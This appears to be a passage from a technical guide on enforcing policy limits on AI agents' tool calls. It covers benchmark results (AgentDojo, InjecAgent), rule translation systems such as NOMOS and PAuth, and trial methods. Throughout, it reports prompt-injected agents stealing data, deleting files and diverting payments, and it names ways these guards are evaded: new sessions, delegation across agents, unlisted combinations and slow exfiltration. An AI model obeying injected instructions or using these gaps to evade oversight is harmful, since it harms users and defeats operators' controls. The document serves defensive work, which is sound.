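One of the system's six checks includes the forbidden combinations. Another compares each call with the declared task, which lists the resources and action types the user expects the agent to need. The other four cover identity, protection against replayed requests, approvals and the audit log.

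Muruaga tested these checks by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, after its first legitimate call, so that the results did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 609 combinations of AgentDojo's tasks and planted attacks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | All six checks |
|---|---|---|
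| Data theft, including payments to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the type of task | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forbidding certain combinations of actions accounts for most of the reduction in theft. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from comparing actions with the declared task, so they aren't evidence for rules based on an agent's earlier actions. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. For instance, if a user asks for a calendar entry, the attacker's calendar entry is also a "write" and fits the task.

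*Bounded Agents* measured the drawbacks separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 949 combinations of task and attack. In the strict setting, the system refused every action that needed approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved actions that had passed all other checks.

| Tasks completed | No checks | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
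| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, utility fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. Users would notice if an office assistant failed one more task in ten, though an operator that handles confidential files may accept that.

The zero for theft shows that Muruaga's lists of forbidden combinations cover AgentDojo's attacks, but an operator's own list might not cover a real attacker's. Muruaga wrote a separate list for each kind of task in the benchmark, and the inserted calls didn't change after a refusal.

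Stopping the attacks in AgentDojo may not even require a history of the agent's earlier calls. Muruaga ran Progent, with handwritten rules, on the same tasks, and no attack succeeded either. Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, about the same as *Bounded Agents* in its interactive setting. Progent's rules check the arguments of each call, such as an email's recipient, so the benchmark's thefts can mostly be stopped one call at a time. History matters more when the agent is normally allowed to write to the outside recipient, a case AgentDojo hardly tests.

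### A new session starts with an empty history

Every rule of this kind depends on where the history begins. AWS keeps a separate history for each session identifier. If the assistant reads a confidential file in one session and its host program then starts another, the new history doesn't include the read, so the engine allows the email. The file's text may still be in the model's context, because a new identifier doesn't clear it. In *Bounded Agents*, splitting the read and the email between two sessions was the only one of 24 attack variants that got through. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation.

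A history can also disappear without an attacker. When an operator adds or changes a rule about history, AWS ends all open sessions, and the agent starts again with an empty record. A compliance officer who tightened the bank's rules at noon would also reset that morning's trading totals. AWS's pages are inconsistent about calls that arrive without an identifier. According to the documentation, such a call fails if the engine has any rule about history, but according to the private-banking post, the service generates a new identifier. If each call got a new identifier, a forbid rule about earlier calls would never apply.

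As with a missing fact, an empty history makes a permit refuse the call and a forbid let it through. The company can therefore turn its rule into a permit, by having the host program record an event each time it empties the model's context:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"send_external_email", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"read_confidential_file"::request{ eventResource: resource }
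  since within 24h
  Action::"start_clean_context"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

Under this rule, the assistant can email outsiders only if its context was cleared in the past 24 hours and it hasn't asked for a confidential file since. If a new session has no record of the context being cleared, the engine refuses the email. The host program must block the model from calling `start_clean_context`, and no other rule can permit the email tool. Clearing the context doesn't remove notes the assistant saved in its memory, so those need their own limits.

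### Harm spread over several agents or days

If the assistant passes its work to a sub-agent, the history has to go with it. Otherwise the assistant could read the file and the sub-agent could send the email. *Bounded Agents* keeps one record for the whole chain of delegation. AWS passes the session automatically between its own agent services, but only within one account and region. If a request goes through a company's own server, that server has to forward the token that identifies the session.

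Agents that don't delegate to each other are harder to cover. Suppose a legal assistant saves a summary of a confidential contract in a shared folder on Monday. On Wednesday, a marketing assistant finds the summary and emails it to an agency. Each agent stayed within its limits, since the legal assistant sent nothing outside the company and the marketing assistant opened what looked like an ordinary document. A history shared by all the company's agents would record both events, but a rule based on it would also block the marketing assistant's email whenever any agent had read something confidential. A label marking the summary as confidential works much better, provided the folder preserves it.

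A similar problem can arise within one session because AWS deletes events after 24 hours. If an assistant reads a file at 09:00 on Monday, the original forbid rule would allow it to send the email at 09:01 on Tuesday, even though the file may still be in its context. The version that requires a record of a clean start would block the email, because that record would have expired too.

Data theft can be slow enough to stay under the limit for any given period. An agent allowed to send a partner 40 customer records a day could send 1,200 in 30 days without any single day looking unusual. The database can keep a monthly count of the records sent to each recipient, across all agents and sessions.

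### Combinations that nobody listed

A list of forbidden combinations has the weakness that default deny is meant to avoid, because it allows any combination that was left off the list. *Bounded Agents* measures the effect of one omission on the 544 data-theft attempts in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prepared attacks. The full list of forbidden pairs stopped every attempt, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was removed.

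An operator can't easily tell when its list of forbidden outcomes is complete. Muruaga measures coverage as the share of listed outcomes that have a matching restriction, so the measure misses any outcome the operator didn't list. The list for office work scored 100%, yet four attacks deleted files because it didn't include the pair of reading and deleting.

Grouping tools by action type makes it practical to review their combinations. The 32 office tools form 496 possible pairs and 29,760 ordered sequences of three different tools, which is too many to review. Grouped into eight types, they form 28 pairs, of which Muruaga forbade seven. But grouping also introduces errors. On Agent Security Bench, 30% of the attacks classed as stealthy succeeded because two tools for exporting data were labeled "write" instead of "send outside".

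A single permitted action is enough to cause harm in InjecAgent's other 510 cases, and 60.4% of these attacks succeeded even with the full list. Those cases need limits on the arguments of each call.

If an agent's work is predictable, its operator can list the permitted sequences of actions and deny all others by default. The refund agent always needs to look up an order before refunding it, so the shop can permit a refund only after the agent has looked up the same order in that session. An injected instruction to refund an order the agent hasn't looked up then fails, even if nobody foresaw it. A general office assistant doesn't follow a fixed sequence, so its operator has to keep adding to a list of forbidden combinations and should give it no access to the most sensitive files.

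## Turning a written rule into an enforced limit

The limits described so far were exact, but most operators start with a sentence in a staff handbook. Suppose the shop's handbook says, "Small refunds may be issued during business hours to verified customers." An employee can apply this rule with common sense, but somebody has to make the decisions in this table before a policy engine can enforce it.

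| Words | Decisions | Where the check gets the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The maximum, whether exactly $100 counts, and whether to add earlier refunds on the order | The amount in the tool call, and the ledger |
| Refunds | Whether store credit and replacements count | The name of the tool |
| May be issued | Whether larger refunds are forbidden or just covered elsewhere | The other rules |
| Business hours | Opening and closing times, time zone, weekends and holidays | The engine's clock and a calendar |
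| Verified | A login or a one-time code, how recent, and for which account | The result of the verification tool |
| Customers | Whether the recipient of a gift counts | The order record |

The model can supply the amount, because the payment service pays the same figure that the check tested, but confirmation that the customer is verified must come from another source.

Suppose the refund tool takes an account, an order and an amount. The rule below combines two examples from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, with shortened names:

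```
permit(principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 100 &&
  context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("13h") &&
  context.system.now.toTime() < duration("21h")
}
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m Action::"verify_identity"::response{
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

The hours match 09:00 to 17:00 in New York only in summer, so somebody has to change them when the clocks change. The last condition requires the same account to have been verified within the past 15 minutes.

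The rule still has two gaps. It allows refunds on a Sunday morning, because AWS's language can't check the day of the week or whether it's a holiday. It also doesn't check that the order belongs to the verified account. That requirement isn't in the handbook, because any employee would take it for granted.

AWS advises people writing rules to state whether a rule counts attempts or completed actions, what period it covers, whose actions it counts and the exact threshold. Some instructions can't become rules. "Act in the customer's best interest" names no action to check, and "remove card numbers before saving the note" requires an edit, which a policy engine can't make because it can only allow or refuse actions.

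### Three ways to produce the rules

**When rules are written by hand**, anyone who can edit them can make them too broad, for instance by writing each condition as a separate permit, so that a call has to meet only one of them. A colleague can find this mistake by trying calls that should fail. Careful rule writers also leave things out. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used nine handwritten rules to score agents against a retail policy. By auditing a sample of calls, they found that the rules had missed a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow and exchanges of an item for itself, so they added two rules to cover these cases.

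A language model can translate a policy document into enforceable rules. AWS's service splits the document into individual rules, sets aside those it can't express, translates the rest and checks the result with a compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model tries again. A translated rule can still be too broad, either because the policy was vague or because the model misread a clear sentence. The service therefore returns each rule beside the sentence it came from, so that someone who knows the policy can compare them.

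**From the user's request for each task.** Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe a system called PAuth that derives the permitted calls from the request itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short program. It has no access to emails or web pages, so text hidden in them can't influence it.
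3. Ordinary software works out from the program which transfer Chase should expect.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns a signed figure of $1,200.
5. Chase allows a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo. When the requests gave every detail, all 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. With the original wording, 71 did. The other requests left something open, such as which channels a new colleague should join. PAuth also asked the user about all 634 calls that departed from the task, and the user could still approve them.

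The user can make these permissions too broad by signing a request that is vague or that the agent has altered. If a detail is in a file, the agent can look it up and propose a new version of the request with the addition highlighted. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could insert an attacker's address this way, and only the user's careful reading would catch it. Surapani and colleagues likewise warn that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

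The translating model can make mistakes too. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that these mistakes will nearly always cause extra questions, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. Their argument is less convincing for conditions. If the model dropped "if the balance is over $1,000", Chase would allow a payment that the user had ruled out.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for services such as Gmail and Slack that uses the permissions those services already define. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new ones, and the system then checks every call. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. *MiniScope* also reports six real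 connectors that had more permissions than they needed.

A hostile plan can include requests for more permissions than the task needs, and again the user has to notice. The service's own permission categories may also be too coarse. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone. There also isn't always a single smallest set of permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope's choice depends on the weight it assigns to each permission, and its designers don't discuss whether another set might be equally small.

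Permissions based on a request suit people who are spending their own money. But the shop's caps are there to restrain the refund agent's customer, so her request can narrow them but mustn't replace them. PAuth similarly distinguishes a cap from a request, so a $500 cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

### From policy to rule in NOMOS

NOMOS compiles a written policy into rules once, and no model takes part in checking calls afterwards. It works in four passes:

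1. **Parse.** Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can't write free code. It picks a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not been authenticated", and the tools that the condition should block. The model does this five times, and a later vote keeps only the rules that most runs agree on.
3. **Resolve.** Software repairs or rejects proposals that can't work.
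4. **Materialise.** Software writes out the remaining rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

An authentication rule shows why the third pass matters. A retail policy told the agent to authenticate each user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past authentication. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule.

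It also looks for rules that check an argument the tool doesn't have, rules that require confirmation to look something up, and conditions that no available tool can satisfy. Structural faults appeared in 29 of 79 proposals for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. After the repairs, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial without these safeguards, most of the resulting rules could never have worked properly.

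A rule can pass every check and still be wrong. The model turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recordings of an unprotected agent. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

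When enforcing the rules, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages. A claim in a hidden instruction that the user has approved a payment therefore doesn't count as approval.

### NOMOS on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page of policy for each of its four areas. They turned the banking page into three rules, which forbid paying anyone who is neither named by the user nor in the transaction history, setting a password that didn't come from the user, and making changes the user didn't request. With these rules, the success rate of attacks on banking fell from 46.5% to zero for Gemma 4 26B and from 44.1% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. The agents still tried to pay the attacker or set the attacker's password in about 41% of the runs, but the gate blocked these attempts.

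The results for Gemma in all four areas show what this cost:

| Area | Attack success without rules | With rules | Tasks completed without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

On Slack, people often ask an agent to act on something it has to find first, such as a link a colleague posted. The rules allow only targets the user named, so they block these requests along with the attacks.

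The zeros on banking also leave out some of the harm, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's stated goal is reached. In 8 of 288 runs with Gemma, a hidden instruction led the agent to pay somebody already in the user's transaction history. The same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs with Llama, and the payments totalled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The gate let these payments through because the policy allowed payments to known payees.

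Llama's office tasks had a similar problem. In nine of 560 runs, the agent deleted emails or files on the attacker's orders. The score didn't count the deletions because the attacker also wanted data sent out, and the gate had blocked that. In a travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for another purpose. AgentDojo did count this leak, but the written policy didn't forbid it, so even a perfect translation of the policy into an enforced limit would have allowed it.

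An attacker might also become a known payee by first sending the user a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks can't do this, so the test doesn't cover it.

The researchers work for the company that built NOMOS and haven't released its code, though their paper includes the rules. They also knew the attacks when they wrote the AgentDojo policies. Their airline and retail tests are better evidence in that respect, because those policies came with a separate benchmark, τ²-bench. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test.

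### What analysis can prove about a rule set

Replaying old conversations tests only the calls they contain. Automated analysis can cover every possible call. Let C be all the calls that could reach the engine and M(r) those that match rule r. Analysis can then look for these faults:

- M(r) = ∅: the rule never matches. A permit for refunds above $200 *and* below $100 has no effect.
- M(r) = C: the rule always matches. A forbid for amounts above $100 *or* below $200 blocks everything.
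- M(permit) ⊆ M(forbid): the forbid cancels the permit.
- M(r₁) ⊆ M(r₂), where both are permits or both forbids: the first rule adds nothing.

According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, its service uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or invalid. "Too permissive" can only mean something like "allows every refund", because the software has no information about which refunds the shop wants to allow. If the shop means $100 but the tool counts in cents, a limit of 100 allows refunds of only up to one dollar, and analyzing the rule alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

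Two of NOMOS's rules had faults of this sort. The travel policy required the user to have requested a calendar event's title and participants, but the rule checked only that the user had requested some change, so an attacker's event got through. The airline rule was too strict and blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. Comparing it with the handwritten rules didn't reveal the error, because those had the same mistake.

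The author can instead write down the right answer for some borderline calls before seeing the rule. For the shop's sentence, these could include a $100 refund at 16:59, the same refund at 17:00, one for $100.01, one on a Sunday and one on another customer's order. The last two would have exposed the gaps in the rule above.

### Trial running

A shop can run new rules for two weeks in the log-only mode of AWS's policy engine, then have staff read the calls the rules would have refused. That mode blocks nothing, so a shop that already has working limits shouldn't use it to test a new one. That shop can instead replay recorded calls through a test engine connected to a refund tool that pays out no money.

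A trial on recorded conversations can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. On the airline recordings, NOMOS would have refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations, mainly because the agent hadn't asked for a fresh confirmation. In live use, the agent could ask again, and overall task success didn't fall.

Any rate of **false denials** needs a clear denominator. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 legitimate refund requests, and its rules refuse 25 requests, 20 of them legitimate. The rules wrongly refused 2% of legitimate requests, but 80% of the refusals were wrong. The first figure measures how many legitimate requests the rules block, and the second helps staff judge how often to doubt a refusal. Wrong refusals are more likely in longer tasks: if each call has an independent 2% chance of one, a task with five calls has a 9.6% chance of at least one.

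**User burden** is the number of questions per task and the time people spend on them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

**Delay** depends mostly on whether a language model makes the decision. NOMOS takes about three microseconds per call. When Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each change instead, the average conversation went from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds.

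A trial reveals rules that are too narrow far better than rules that are too broad, since the log contains only calls that the agent happened to make. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore offered five defences calls that AgentDojo's tasks didn't need and recorded which ones they allowed. A call that could move money counted 27 times as much as a harmless read. In this table, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or made the decisions:

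| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |

The first four are too close to rank on the unneeded calls they allowed, but some burden the user much more than others. Progent's figure counts each call once, at the earliest point where it could occur. Its rules tighten during a task, and over the whole task it allowed only 3.4%.

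In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. The rules Sonnet 5 wrote for Progent and AC4A allowed this, but also allowed a rent of zero. Checking only that the task succeeded and attacks failed would not have revealed this. Results also varied between runs on identical input, with AC4A's share of unneeded calls ranging from 9.6% to 13.6%. An operator with a fixed policy should generate the rules once, review them and keep that version.

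### Loosening a limit after complaints

Limits that change only in response to complaints will tend to loosen, because customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund, but nobody complains when an agent has a permission it doesn't need.

Users loosen limits in the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for file searches in a sales project. The permission outlasts the task, and the search tool can also read the user's home folder. Each later search is authorised, but the agent keeps access it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes correct decisions on single calls from least privilege over time.

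NOMOS's banking policy became looser during development. The first version required a separate confirmation before any change, but AgentDojo's users give a single instruction and never confirm anything, so legitimate tasks failed. The researchers replaced the confirmation with a check that the user had asked for the change. This check treats any payment to a known payee as requested. The original requirement would probably have stopped the diverted payments, but also many legitimate ones.

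The shop should first find out why the agent refused. If the coded rule is stricter than the handbook, a developer can correct it and have a colleague review the change, because the policy stays the same. If the handbook itself is too strict, the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the losses, such as the head of finance for a refund cap. The support worker who took the complaint shouldn't decide, because they see the unhappy customer but not the fraud that the limit prevented. The agent can report which limit blocked it, but it must not be able to change the rule.

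Tightening a limit is less risky than loosening one, so any supervisor on duty should be able to tighten a limit immediately. A solver like Progent's can check whether a change tightens or loosens a limit.

The change should also be no larger than needed to address the complaint. If customers object to waiting overnight, the shop could allow refunds of up to $30 until 22:00 and leave the other hours unchanged. The request to the head of finance should include the most the change could cost, which would be $300 a night if total evening refunds were capped at that amount. If the change expired after, say, a month, someone would have to decide whether to renew it, with the evening refund figures available.
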